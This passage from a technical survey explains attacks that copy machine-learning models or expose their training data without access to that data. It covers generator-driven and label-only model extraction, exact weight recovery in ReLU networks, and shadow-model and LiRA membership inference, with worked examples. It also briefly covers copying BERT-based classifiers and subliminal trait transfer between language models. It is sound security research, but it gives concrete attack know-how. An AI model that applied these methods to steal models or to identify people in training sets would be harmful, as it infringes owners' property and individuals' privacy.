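H = −(α₁ log α₁ + α₂ log α₂ + … + α₁₀ log α₁₀).

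Answers spread evenly over all ten classes give log 10, or 2.30. Answers split evenly between three classes give log 3, or 1.10.

| Pictures used as queries | Entropy of the target's answers | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | 1.05 | 18.4% |
| SVHN house numbers | 1.10 | 36.9% |
| Random noise | 1.20 | 32.8% |
| Images generated for variety | 1.95 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.16 | 88.8% |
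| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2.30 | 92.5% |

Photographs of faces did worse than noise, so realism alone doesn't help. A CIFAR-10 model has no class for faces and assigns nearly all of them to a few labels, which gives the copy little information about the other labels. The images in the fourth row come from a generator that Liu and colleagues trained only to make the copy's outputs as varied as possible. They look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs but worked as well as CIFAR-100 photographs.

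Some of these figures differ from those of Truong and colleagues, who got 66.6% with house numbers and 10.0% with noise. Liu and colleagues used far more queries in the noise attack, which may explain the difference for noise, but the difference for house numbers is harder to explain.

Liu and colleagues admit that variety is not the only factor, since the attack of Truong and colleagues does well with images that get less varied answers. Variety is also hard to separate from resemblance, because pictures that resemble the training data tend to get varied answers. Liu and colleagues found that the generated images lay closer to the real photographs than noise did in the target's internal representation. Resemblance may therefore matter, but in the target's representation rather than to the human eye. An advantage of entropy is that an outsider can calculate it from the target's answers without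 having any training images.

### Letting a generator choose the queries

An attacker without suitable pictures can train a network to make them. In the method of Truong and colleagues, a generator G turns random numbers z into an image, and both the target V and the copy S classify it. The copy learns to reduce the disagreement L between the two, while the generator learns to increase it:

min over S, max over G: average of L(V(G(z)), S(G(z))).

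The generators used for model inversion learned what a face looks like from real faces, but this one has no real images to learn from. It is trained to produce images on which the copy currently disagrees with the original classifier, so it has to find new disagreements as the copy improves. Truong and colleagues saw no similarity between its images and the CIFAR-10 photographs.

They measure disagreement by summing, over all classes, the absolute difference between the two models' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The more common choice, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives the generator less and less guidance as the copy approaches the target. The copy reached 76.7% accuracy with that divergence, compared with 88.1% using the logit difference.

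Most services return probabilities but not logits, so the attacker has to estimate the logits. The logarithm of each probability equals the logit plus a constant that is the same for every class. In the networks that Truong and colleagues checked, the logits averaged almost exactly zero, so the attacker can estimate them by subtracting the mean of the logarithms from each logarithm. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the logarithms are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, their mean is −1.42, and the estimated logits are 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. Skipping this correction reduced the copy's accuracy to 73.2%.

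To improve the generator, the attacker also has to know how the disagreement changes when the image changes. That depends on the target's weights, which the attacker can't see, so they estimate it with extra queries. They nudge the image x by a small step ε = 0.001 in a random direction u and calculate

slope along u ≈ (L(x + εu) − L(x)) / ε.

If the disagreement rises from 2.000 to 2.003, the slope is 3, and the generator should shift its images along u. If the disagreement falls, the shift should be in the opposite direction.

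A 32-by-32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a single random direction reveals very little of the full gradient, but it was enough to train the copy. With one direction per image, the copy reached 85% accuracy after 10 million queries. Using ten directions doubled that to 20 million, because the better estimates used up queries that could have trained the copy. Only the sign of the slope had to be right, and when Truong and colleagues reversed it at random half the time, the copy's accuracy never exceeded 20%.

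The attack copied the SVHN model with 2 million queries, and the copy's accuracy was 95.2%, one percentage point below the target's. For CIFAR-10, it took 20 million queries to reach 88.1% and 30 million to reach 89.9%. These totals exclude any queries used to find good training settings, and the results seem sensitive to those settings.

The 50,000 CIFAR-100 photographs produced a copy with 93.5% accuracy, while the generator needed 400 times as many queries and produced a worse copy. An attacker with related photographs knows roughly where the real inputs lie and can use every query there. The generator has to find informative images by trial and error, and each trial uses queries. It can find where the copy and the target disagree, but not whether real photographs fall there, so some of the effort goes into corrections that don't affect the copy's accuracy.

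### Fewer queries and only labels

If a service returns only the top label, the attacker can't estimate slopes this way, because a tiny change to an image rarely changes the label. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, avoided the problem by computing gradients through the copy, whose weights the attacker knows. These gradients are a poor substitute for the target's at first, but they improve as the copy comes to resemble the target. They also gave the generator a weak prior by first training it on unrelated photographs or on artificial pictures of overlapping shapes. Their attack used about 8 million queries against a CIFAR-10 model, while an earlier label-only method needed 4 billion.

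*Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) uses only 30,000 queries. Its generator produces images spread out along the copy's decision boundaries, where the copy and the target are most likely to disagree. When both models give an image the same label, the attacker also flips and rotates it and assumes that the label stays the same, which yields more training data without more queries. The copies reached 66.6% on SVHN and 43.9% on CIFAR-10. These results beat the other methods in the paper's comparison, including the one by Truong and colleagues, which got 20.2% and 12.4% with 250,000 queries. They are still far below what an attacker can achieve with 50,000 related photographs.

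Other recent attacks save queries by using outside knowledge about images. *DiMEx* (2026) searches among the outputs of a pretrained diffusion model, usually with fewer than 100,000 queries, because a generator that starts from scratch wastes many of its early queries on noise. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate images resembling the target's kind of data, then sent the most informative ones. With 10,000 queries that returned only labels, their copy of a CIFAR-10 model reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for the original. The earlier label-only attacks in their comparison that used no real images needed 1 million to 20 million queries and reached accuracies between 30% and 88%.

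Researchers call such attacks "data-free" because the attacker holds no real images, but the attacker in this test still had considerable prior knowledge from two downloaded models. Stable Diffusion had learned from a vast number of photographs, and the copy again started from weights trained on ImageNet. Real images still worked better for the same number of queries. With 10,000 queries, a copy trained on related photographs from a set called CINIC-10 reached 85.9% accuracy, and one trained on images from the target's own distribution reached 93.1%.

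### Judging a copy without real images

An attacker who has no real images also has trouble telling whether the copy is any good. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) tracked a copy of a CIFAR-10 model made by DisGUIDE, a leading label-only attack. The copy was right 51% of the time after 7.4 million queries and 74% of the time after 8.8 million. Its accuracy swings because the generator keeps changing, so the copy learns from a different mixture of images in each round. A researcher can test the copy on CIFAR-10 photographs and keep the best version, but an attacker without such photographs is left with the version that exists when the queries run out.

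To steady the attack, Nguyen and colleagues train the generator to keep the features that its useful images share from one round to the next. Like DisGUIDE, their method trains two copies and looks for images on which the copies disagree. At least one copy must be wrong about the target's output on such an image, and finding these images requires no queries. After 10 million queries, their copy's accuracy reached 85.2%, against 81.8% for DisGUIDE, and varied about half as much over the last quarter of the attack.

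Nguyen and colleagues also noticed an unstated assumption in the earlier work. DisGUIDE had rescaled the target's training images to values between −1 and 1, the same range as the generator's output. An outsider is unlikely to know the exact range. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the attacks without this match, the method of Truong and colleagues reached only 59% on CIFAR-10 with 30 million queries, compared with 89.9% in the original paper. Other differences between the experiments may have contributed. Still, the earlier results may have depended partly on knowing the valid input range, which is about the least an attacker could know about the data.

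An attacker who tests the copy on their own images can overestimate or underestimate how often it agrees with the target. In one test in *Attackers Can Do Better*, the attacker made a copy using 45,000 images from Stable Diffusion. The copy agreed with the target on 97.5% of the other Stable Diffusion images set aside for checking, but on 74.0% of real CIFAR-10 photographs. With CINIC-10 photographs, which are harder to classify than CIFAR-10, the attacker would have measured 83.5% agreement when the true figure was 91.8%. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that attackers with simpler data overestimate their copies and those with more complex data underestimate them.

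### Nonsense text and noise images

The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that data-free extraction is no longer limited to images. In an early attack on text models, described in *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2020) copied classifiers built on BERT, a language model that Google had released to the public. Their queries were meaningless sequences of words drawn at random from the 10,000 most common in a collection of Wikipedia text. In judging whether film reviews were positive, the copy was right 90% of the time and the target 93%. On the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 76% and 86%.

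Nonsense text worked in this attack, whereas noise images had been useless against the CIFAR-10 model. One difference is that the text consisted of common English words, so the attacker had a realistic vocabulary, though not realistic word frequencies. Another is that the copy started from the public version of BERT, which already contained a great deal of knowledge about English. When Krishna and colleagues trained a copy without that start on the same kind of answers, it did much worse. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) counts this attack among the technical foundations of a current threat to AI companies, in which a competitor spreads queries over many accounts and trains a model on the answers.

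A student network can learn a task from a teacher's outputs on pure noise if both networks start with the same weights. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave two small networks the same random initial weights and trained one of them, the teacher, to recognise handwritten digits. Besides its ten outputs for the digits, the teacher had three extra outputs that played no part in its training. The student then learned to reproduce only these three outputs, and only on images of random noise. It never saw a digit or the teacher's digit outputs, yet it classified more than half of the MNIST test digits correctly. A student with different initial weights did not learn to classify digits this way.

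A short calculation shows why the initial weights matter. Suppose that both networks start with the weights θ₀ and that training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For any input x, the teacher's outputs then change by approximately J(x)Δ, where the matrix J(x) records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student that starts from θ₀ and tries to match those outputs takes its first step in the direction J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

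Δᵀ J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ = |J(x)Δ|²,

which is a square and so can't be negative. Whatever x is, the step never leads away from the teacher's weights, and it usually leads towards them. If the student starts elsewhere, its outputs respond to its weights in a different way and the argument fails.

Cloud and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a single small training step. They also found the effect in language models, where a teacher model that favored owls passed this preference to its student through lists of numbers, but generally not when the two came from different base models. If a company has built its product on a public model, an outsider who starts from the same model is in the student's position, and knowing the initial weights takes the place of knowing about the data.

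### Recovering the weights exactly

An attacker who wants to match the target everywhere can sometimes calculate its weights instead of training a copy. This works for networks made of ReLU units. Such a unit adds up its inputs with certain weights, adds a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive. Otherwise it outputs zero. Take a network with two inputs and one unit:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 3).

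The attacker knows the form of the function but not the numbers 2, −1 and −3. They keep x₂ at 1 and try the values 0, 1, 4 and 5 for x₁. The outputs are 0, 0, 4 and 6. The last two give a slope of 2, and the line through those points reaches zero at x₁ = 2, so the unit switches on at (2, 1). A fifth query, at (4, 2), returns 3 where (4, 1) returned 4, so the output falls by 1 when x₂ rises by 1. The weights are therefore 2 and −1, and because the sum has to be zero at (2, 1), the constant is −3. The attacker has recovered the function for every possible input with five queries, without knowing what the training data looked like.

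A larger ReLU network is also made up of linear pieces, with a bend wherever some unit switches on or off. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes the attack on such a network in three steps:

1. The attacker searches the input space for points where a unit switches.
2. At each of these points, they measure the slopes on both sides. The change in slope reveals the unit's weights, up to a common factor. A single point often reveals only some of the weights, so the attacker has to collect several and work out which ones belong to the same unit.
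3. They determine the sign of the common factor, which decides on which side of the bend the unit is active.

The size of the factor doesn't matter, since doubling a unit's weights and constant while halving the weight on its output leaves the network's function unchanged. The attacker does need the sign, but can't get it from the bend alone, because max(0, z) and z + max(0, −z) are the same function. In the example, the attacker could see which side was flat. In a larger network, the other units produce slopes on both sides, so the attacker needs more evidence.

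Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov began this line of work with *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), which treats the weights much like the secret key of a cipher. Their attack, which needed the network's raw numerical outputs, extracted a digit classifier with 100,000 weights using about 3 million queries. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸ on any input.

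An attacker who receives only labels can't measure slopes, but can trace the boundary where the label changes, say from 3 to 8. This boundary is straight within one linear piece of the network and bends where a unit switches. The attacker can then use the boundary's directions on either side of the bend in place of the slopes.

Until recently, the hardest part of the label-only attack was finding the signs. The existing method followed the boundary in both directions until the boundary bent again, starting from 100 to 1,000 points for each unit. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) found the signs without further queries. An active unit adds its weights to the direction of the boundary, so on the active side that direction tends to align more strongly with the unit's weights or with their opposite. With 50 bends per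 unit, this method got 506 of 510 signs right in a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 units.

They then ran the complete attack on smaller networks, which had four or six hidden layers of only 16 units each and classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothes. The copies gave the same label as the targets on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs. These inputs were Gaussian noise, so the figure measures agreement across the input space in general rather than on digits or clothes. The attack missed units that never or almost never switch on.

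Ito and colleagues list four conditions for attacks of this kind:

- The attacker knows the number of layers and units.
- The network consists of fully connected ReLU layers, which rules out most modern image and language models.
- The attacker can submit any real numbers as input. A service that accepts only ordinary image files, with whole brightness values from 0 to 255, doesn't allow this.
- The network computes with high precision.

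If the attack uses numerical outputs, the service must also report them precisely, because rounding to two decimals would hide the small differences the attacker uses to calculate slopes. The attacker can succeed without knowing the data only because they know so much about the model and can query it so freely.

Depth also makes extraction harder. In theory, the number of queries a label-only attack needs grows only polynomially with the size of the network. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) questions this, because the attacker may have great difficulty finding the necessary bends. Results for large language models are partial so far. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* cites work from 2024 that recovered some of the weights of commercial models.

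## Membership inference with shadow models trained on substitute data

A shadow model imitates the target model, but the attacker chooses its training records. The attacker can therefore compare its outputs on members (records in its training set) and non-members, then look for the same difference in the target's outputs. Model extraction also imitates the target, but its goal is a copy that gives the same answers. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced the shadow-model method and tried it with several substitutes for real training data.

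### Learning from models with known members

The attack needs only the target's confidence scores and has five steps:

1. The attacker collects records in the same format as the target's training data and, ideally, from the same distribution.
2. They train several shadow models on different random selections of these records, with the same learning algorithm or the same online training service that the target's owner used.
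3. They run each shadow model on its own training records and on an equal number of records it hasn't seen, and label the resulting scores "in" or "out".
4. They train a classifier, the attack model, to tell the two kinds of scores apart. Each class gets its own attack model, because scores depend heavily on the class.
5. They send the record in question to the target and pass its scores to the attack model for that record's class.

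If the shadow models give the right answer a score of around 99% for their training records and 60% for other records, the attack model learns to treat a score near 99% as a sign of membership. Such a gap is typical of overfitted models, which do much better on their training records than on new ones.

Shokri and colleagues attacked models that they had trained through Google's and Amazon's online services, which didn't disclose what kind of model they built. In one task, the model sorted shoppers into 100 groups according to which of 600 products they had bought. Google's model correctly classified 99.9% of its 10,000 training records but only 66% of other shoppers. On an even mix of members and non-members, 93.5% of the records that the attack labeled as members had been in the training data. With only two groups, the model correctly classified 98% of new shoppers, and the attack's precision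 fell to 50.5%, barely better than guessing.

### Substitutes for real records

In those tests, the shadow data came from the same collection as the training data. Shokri and colleagues then tried three substitutes. For a model trained on the places that people in Bangkok had visited, they used real records but replaced 10% or 20% of the entries with random values. For the shopping model, they generated artificial records from marginal statistics, so that each product appeared as often as in reality but independently of the others. They also generated shopping records using only the target model's outputs.

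That last method starts from a random record and a group, say group 37. The attacker changes up to 128 of the 600 entries at a time and keeps a change unless it lowers the target's score for group 37. After about ten rejected changes in a row, they halve the number of entries they change, to a minimum of four. Once group 37 has the highest score and that score is above 20%, they accept the record with a probability equal to that score, and otherwise keep searching. Each record took 156 queries on average, so the 30,000 records in the experiment needed about 4.7 million queries.

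Half of the tested records were members, so the false-positive rate in the table's last column can be calculated from the other two figures.

| Target | Shadow data | Precision | Members found | Non-members accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Real records | 93.5% | 99.4% | 7% |
| Shopping | Samples from marginals | 79.5% | 99.1% | 26% |
| Shopping | Records found by querying | 89.6% | 52.6% | 6% |
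| Locations | Real records | 67.8% | 98% | 47% |
| Locations | Real records, 10% noise | 66.6% | 99% | 50% |
| Locations | Real records, 20% noise | 61.3% | 100% | 63% |

Even with real shadow data, the attack on the location model was weak, wrongly labeling nearly half of all non-members as members. The result with 10% noise is therefore limited evidence for Shokri and colleagues' claim that the attack tolerates wrong assumptions about the data. Against the shopping model, shadow data generated from marginal statistics produced nearly four times as many false positives as real data did.

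Using records found by querying the target model did not increase false positives, but the attack missed almost half of the members. Its precision was also below 10% for a few groups. Each of these groups made up less than 0.6% of the training data, and some had fewer than 30 records. The target model had learned too little about them to guide the search. The attacker could therefore do without prior knowledge of the distribution only where querying the target model revealed it.

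The target gives high scores to all records found this way, but they can still be used to train the attack model. The "in" and "out" records come from the same search, so the attack model has to learn a subtler difference than high versus low confidence. The search is the main limitation. Shokri and colleagues warn that it may fail for high-resolution images, where an attacker who starts from random pixels may find only noise, as in model inversion.

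### Transfer between unrelated datasets

In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2019) dropped the requirement that shadow data resemble the target model's training data. They trained a single shadow model and gave the attack model only the three highest scores, in descending order and without class names. A list such as 0.98, 0.01, 0.005 looks the same whether the input was a photograph or an email, so the attacker can train the shadow model on one kind of data and attack a model trained on another.

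Against a CIFAR-100 classifier, the attack had a precision of 95% and found 95% of the members when the shadow data came from the same collection. Photographs of faces worked just as well, and posts from internet newsgroups gave a precision of 94% and found 93% of the members. Unrelated data sometimes did better than data from the same collection. Against a model that sorted newsgroup posts, using shopping records as shadow data raised the precision from 88% to 93%.

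To find out why an attack model trained on one dataset can work on another, Salem and colleagues plotted the three highest scores for members and non-members of different datasets. For CIFAR-100 and the newsgroup posts, the members of both datasets clustered together, and the same boundary separated them from the non-members. The attack model had learned the pattern of scores that an overfitted model gives its training records, and this pattern didn't depend on the content of the data. For handwritten digits and shopping records in ten groups, there were no clear clusters, and the attack didn't transfer.

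Another attack uses no shadow model. The attacker sends the target 1,000 random inputs, such as images of static, and records the highest score for each. The attacker then sets a threshold that about 10% of these scores exceed, and classifies any record with a highest score above it as a member. This requires knowing only the valid input range. The attack worked well for CIFAR-100, where the target's highest scores for static were much the same as for photographs outside its training set, but poorly for shopping records in ten groups.

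An attacker in the real world would probably collect similar images from the internet. He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR*, tested this by downloading about 550 images for each of the hundred CIFAR-100 classes from the Korean website Naver and shrinking them to CIFAR-100's size. With these as shadow data, the attack correctly classified 98.3% of an even mix of members and non-members, compared with 98.2% for shadow data from CIFAR-100 itself. Using photographs of places, with entirely different classes, as shadow data also made almost no difference (95.8% against 96.0% in a separate comparison). He, Li and colleagues conclude that attackers don't need data from the training distribution and that earlier work underestimated the threat.

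But their target models were easy to attack. The CIFAR-100 models classified every training image correctly but, on average, only 32.5% of other images. An attacker who calls a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly would be right about all members and 67.5% of non-members, or 84% overall, without any shadow data. The ML-Leaks target was even more overfitted, with a gap of 78 percentage points between training and test accuracy. When Salem and colleagues trained it with dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, the precision of their attack with matching shadow data fell from 95% to 61%, while the model's accuracy fell only from 22% to 21%.

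### A separate test for every record

The attacks described so far apply one rule to every record, or at most one rule per class, but some records are easier to classify than others. A model may have high confidence on a typical photograph of a ship that was not in its training data, and much lower confidence on an unusual one unless it was trained on that photograph. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) therefore estimates, for each record, how confident a model would be with and without that record in its training data.

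The attacker trains many shadow models on random selections of data, half of them with the record x and half without. They run all the models on x, note the probability p that each assigns to the correct class, and convert it to

φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

Probabilities pile up near 0 and 1, but after this conversion they roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one Gaussian to the "in" models, with mean μ_in and variance σ²_in, and another to the "out" models. They then query the target and calculate

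Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out),

where φ is the converted score from the target and N is the height of the Gaussian at that point. A large Λ means that the score is much more likely if x was a member. The attacker calls x a member when Λ is above a threshold. If they knew the two distributions of scores exactly, no other test based on that score would find more members at the same false-positive rate.

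Suppose the target gives the correct class a probability of 99.75% for both the odd ship and the typical ship, so φ is about 6 for each, and all the Gaussians have a standard deviation of 1. For the odd ship, the "out" models average 3 and the "in" models average 6, so Λ is about 90, which is strong evidence of membership. For the typical ship, the "out" models average 6 and the "in" models average 7, so Λ is about 0.6, which is weak evidence against membership.

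Fitting a Gaussian to the "out" models' scores lets the attacker estimate very small false-positive rates from a limited number of models. The related attack by Ye and colleagues counts how many "out" models score as high as the target, so with 256 models it can't aim for a rate below 1 in 256, or 0.4%. With the fitted Gaussian, the attacker can extrapolate to 0.1% or less, as long as the real scores follow the curve that far into the tail.

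The version described so far is the online attack, which requires new shadow models whenever the attacker wants to test new records. The offline attack trains shadow models only once and never on the tested records, so the attacker has only the "out" Gaussian. They calculate the probability that a non-member would score at least as high as x did,

p_out = Pr[Z ≥ φ], where Z ~ N(μ_out, σ²_out),

and call x a member if this is below the false-positive rate they are willing to accept. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the offline attack found at most a fifth fewer members than the online one at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

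At that rate, the online attack with 256 shadow models found 8.4% of the members of a CIFAR-10 model and 27.6% of those of a CIFAR-100 model. The attack of Shokri and colleagues found 0.3% and 1.6% under the same conditions. The two attacks were much closer in plain accuracy, at 63.8% and 59.6% for CIFAR-10. Much of the improvement came from treating each record separately. Without that, rescaling the scores and sending extra queries raised the share of members found by the simplest attack only from 0% to 0.1%.

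### What happens when the calibration data are wrong

LiRA is stronger because it estimates a mean and a spread for each record, but this also gives the attacker many more estimates to get wrong. If the attacker applies one rule to all records, a rough idea of how confident models are about members and non-members in general is enough. With LiRA, the attacker has to predict how a model trained on data like the target's, but without a particular record, would score that record.

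Suppose the typical ship from the earlier example is a non-member. The attacker's substitute data contain few ships like it, so the "out" models trained on those data give it an average score of 3 instead of 6. The offline attack then estimates that a non-member has a 0.13% chance of scoring 6 or higher, when the true figure is 50%. The photograph looks like a member because the target was trained on many similar ships and the shadow models were not.

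Carlini and colleagues tested mismatched data with CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with 210,000 ImageNet photographs of the same ten kinds of object. Shadow data from the same distribution as the target's training set worked equally well whether or not the two sets shared records. When they trained the target on CIFAR-10 and the shadow models on the ImageNet photographs, the attack found fewer members at low false-positive rates but had a higher AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. They call the increase surprising and do not explain it.

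*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) reports that every attack it compared was affected when the target model was trained on CIFAR-10 and the shadow models on CINIC-10. RMIA, which compares the evidence for a record with the evidence for other records from the population, still had an AUC up to 25% higher than LiRA's when both used two shadow models. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) trained shadow models on the CIFAR-10 part of CINIC-10 and the target on the ImageNet part, and reports that all the individual attacks did significantly worse than with matching data.

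The tested non-members can also come from a different source than the members. In *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, offline LiRA did little better than guessing when the members came from CIFAR-10 and the non-members from CINIC-10. A simple confidence threshold had a high AUC in the same test because the target model assigned lower confidence to the CINIC-10 images. However, the threshold was partly distinguishing between the two datasets, and it identified few members at low false-positive rates.

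Shadow models give no direct estimate for a class that is missing from the substitute data. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) addresses this problem with quantile regression, which predicts a threshold from the record itself. Other methods use the target's outputs to make the shadow models more like it. Ye and colleagues use self-distillation, in which a new model learns from those outputs, and *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) describes shadow models trained to mimic the particular target. The attacker must still find suitable inputs for that training, as in model extraction.

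### Removing the assumptions one at a time

*ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much LiRA depends on each of three usual assumptions: that the attacker knows the target's training settings, has non-members from the training distribution, and knows what share of the candidates are members. To test the second assumption, the attacker was given 50,000 candidate images, 30,000 from the training distribution and 20,000 from another dataset. The target had trained on 25,000 of the 30,000. The attacker couldn't tell which images came from the other dataset and trained each shadow model on a random half of the pool, so about 40% of each shadow model's training images came from that dataset.

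Golbari and colleagues also propose an attack of their own, ImpMIA, which uses no shadow models but needs the target's weights. Under certain conditions, training leads to weights that are approximately a weighted sum of contributions from individual training records:

θ ≈ λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ.

Here θ stands for the weights, and gᵢ is the direction in which changing the weights would make the model classify record i more decisively. The attacker can calculate gᵢ for every candidate and solve for the coefficients λᵢ. Records with large coefficients are likely members. The method works best when the candidates include the whole training set, although Golbari and colleagues report that it remains competitive with only 10% of the set among the candidates.

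The table gives the share of members that each attack found on CINIC-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

| What the attacker doesn't know or have | LiRA | ImpMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| Training settings | 5.8% | 3.7% |
| Non-members from the training distribution | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| Share of members among the candidates | 5.7% | 5.2% |
| All three | 2.3% | 5.3% |

The foreign images reduced LiRA's performance more than any other single change. With them, LiRA found about 930 of the 25,000 members instead of about 1,900, with two or three false positives in either case. When every assumption held, LiRA did twice as well as ImpMIA, even though it had no access to the weights. ImpMIA's higher figures in the last two rows may be due to the larger pool of 80,000 candidates, which Golbari and colleagues say affects the measurement.

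Little of this shows in the AUC. With all three assumptions removed, LiRA still had an AUC of 0.88, against 0.87 for ImpMIA. A high AUC is also easy to achieve in such a mixed pool without using the model. Anyone who could recognise the foreign images could label them all non-members and the rest members. In the pool of 50,000, these labels would be right 90% of the time, but 5,000 of the 25,000 non-members would be wrongly labelled as members.

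### Why mismatch matters in some tests and not in others

He et al. found that using shadow data from the internet did not weaken the attack, while Golbari et al. found that using images from a different source halved LiRA's success. These results are compatible because the tests used different attacks, targets and measures of success.

For mismatched data, He and colleagues used the ML-Leaks attack, which relies only on the three highest scores. Its shadow data need to produce similar patterns of confidence, and even text can do this if the shadow model is overfitted in the same way. The targets were so overfitted that members and non-members hardly overlapped, so a roughly correct threshold was good enough. LiRA relies on smaller differences that vary from record to record, so its shadow data must also resemble the target's data in content. This explains why switching from photographs to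 newsgroup posts barely weakened the ML-Leaks attack, while changing the source of similar photographs weakened LiRA. When an attack applies one rule to every record, the distance between the datasets seems to matter less than whether the same threshold separates members from non-members in both.

The measure of success matters because a mismatch multiplies the false-positive rate by more when the intended rate is lower. The ML-Leaks attack found 95% of members with 95% precision, so it wrongly labelled 5% of non-members as members, which is 500 times the rate Golbari and colleagues allowed. Suppose again that a mismatch raises non-members' scores by half a standard deviation. A threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate will then produce a rate of 12.6%, about 2.5 times as high. A threshold set for 0.01% will produce 0.064%, more than six times as high.

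Even the figures for LiRA may understate the attacker's difficulty. Carlini and colleagues and Golbari and colleagues report how many members an attack finds at a false-positive rate of exactly 0.1% or 0.01%, but only someone who knows the true members can set the threshold that precisely. These results wouldn't change if a mismatch raised every score by the same amount, so the losses they show come from records ranked in the wrong order. An outsider who sets the threshold with shadow models also faces error in the threshold itself.

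Jebreel and Sánchez repeated LiRA with different random seeds and variations in training, using shadow data from the right distribution. At extremely low false-positive rates, the set of flagged records changed greatly from run to run, while the overall ranking of records was more stable. Reliability is therefore a problem for an investigator who wants to accuse someone over a single record, even when the shadow data come from the right distribution. Images from the internet are probably good enough as shadow data if the investigator only wants to know whether a model is badly overfitted.

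### Inferring facts about the distribution

The attacker might try to learn about the training distribution from the target itself. In distribution inference, they look for a property of the training data as a whole, such as the share of women, instead of testing individual records. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (Naidu, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that trains a model to predict sepsis risk. An insurer queries the model to find out whether the patients came mainly from intensive care or the emergency department. In another example, a competitor wants to know whether an online sports shop has many young customers.

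The standard definition is a game with a known distribution D and two known ways of altering it, G₀ and G₁. For example, one might produce a population that is half women and the other a population that is 20% women. The model's owner secretly picks one, draws a training set from the resulting distribution, and trains a model. The attacker queries the model and guesses which alteration the owner picked. Since the attacker knows both distributions, they can train shadow models on samples from each and see which group the owner's model resembles more.

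This doesn't work for every property. The model's answers have to depend on it in some way. Naidu derives a limit on the attacker's advantage, meaning how much more often they guess a given version when it is true than when it is false:

advantage ≤ Δ × W.

Here Δ is the largest difference between two groups, such as men and women, in how often the model gives a positive prediction to people with the same true label. W measures how much the share of each group differs between the two versions. If Δ is 10 percentage points and W is 0.3, the limit is 3 percentage points. If the model treated the groups identically, an attacker would learn nothing about their proportions from it. In tests with census data on income, further training with a fairness penalty reduced the gap that the attacker exploits from about 15% to under 4%.

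The proof equates the attacker's advantage with the difference in the overall rate of positive predictions. An attacker who averages the answers to 10,000 queries could estimate that rate to within about half a percentage point and might detect a 3-point difference quite reliably. The bound may therefore offer less protection than it seems to.

Distribution inference could give limited help to an attacker with no suitable shadow data. Someone with several collections of photographs could test which one best matches the target's behaviour, and someone with hospital records could adjust the proportions of age groups before training shadow models. But the method only chooses between candidates the attacker already has. Even a perfect choice among 1,000 candidate distributions provides only about 10 bits of information, far too little to describe what faces or medical records look like. If none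 of the candidates is close to the real distribution, the test will still pick one of them.

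## Membership inference for a class the auditor cannot obtain

An auditor may want to know whether a company trained a model on child sexual abuse material. Training shadow models to imitate that model would require examples of the material, which the auditor may not legally possess. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that developers in the UK risked criminal liability for making or holding such images, even for safety tests. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* announces powers to appoint authorised testers, but these testers would check what a model can generate rather than what it was trained on.

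*Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (Thaker, Kale, Wu and Smith) describes the unseen-class setting, in which the auditor has records from the other classes in the target's training distribution but none from the class in question. A police force might hold a few suspect records and send them to the target, but nobody is allowed to train an attack on them. Auditors of medical or proprietary data can face the same problem. Earlier tests of distribution shift, such as replacing CIFAR-10 photographs with ImageNet ones, still gave the attacker examples of every class.

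### Why shadow models fail

A classifier trained without ships gives the label "ship" almost no probability. Suppose the shadow models give it 0.01% for a photograph of a ship. The target was trained on thousands of other ships and gives it 90%, although this photograph was not among them. LiRA converts these probabilities to log-odds of −9.2 and 2.2. If the shadow models' scores have a standard deviation of 1, the target's score is more than 11 standard deviations above LiRA's estimated mean for non-members. LiRA therefore wrongly classifies the photograph as a member, and it will do the same for nearly every ship that the target recognises.

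A tester who had some non-member ships could raise the threshold until only 1% of them exceeded it. That would remove most of the false positives, but the attack would still lack its main advantage, an estimate of how confident a model should be about each ship. Thaker and colleagues found that, with the threshold set this way, LiRA did about as well on a missing class as a single threshold for all records, and often worse. The shadow models did even worse with a score that doesn't use the missing label, the gap between the target's two highest logits.

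### How RMIA can exaggerate the error

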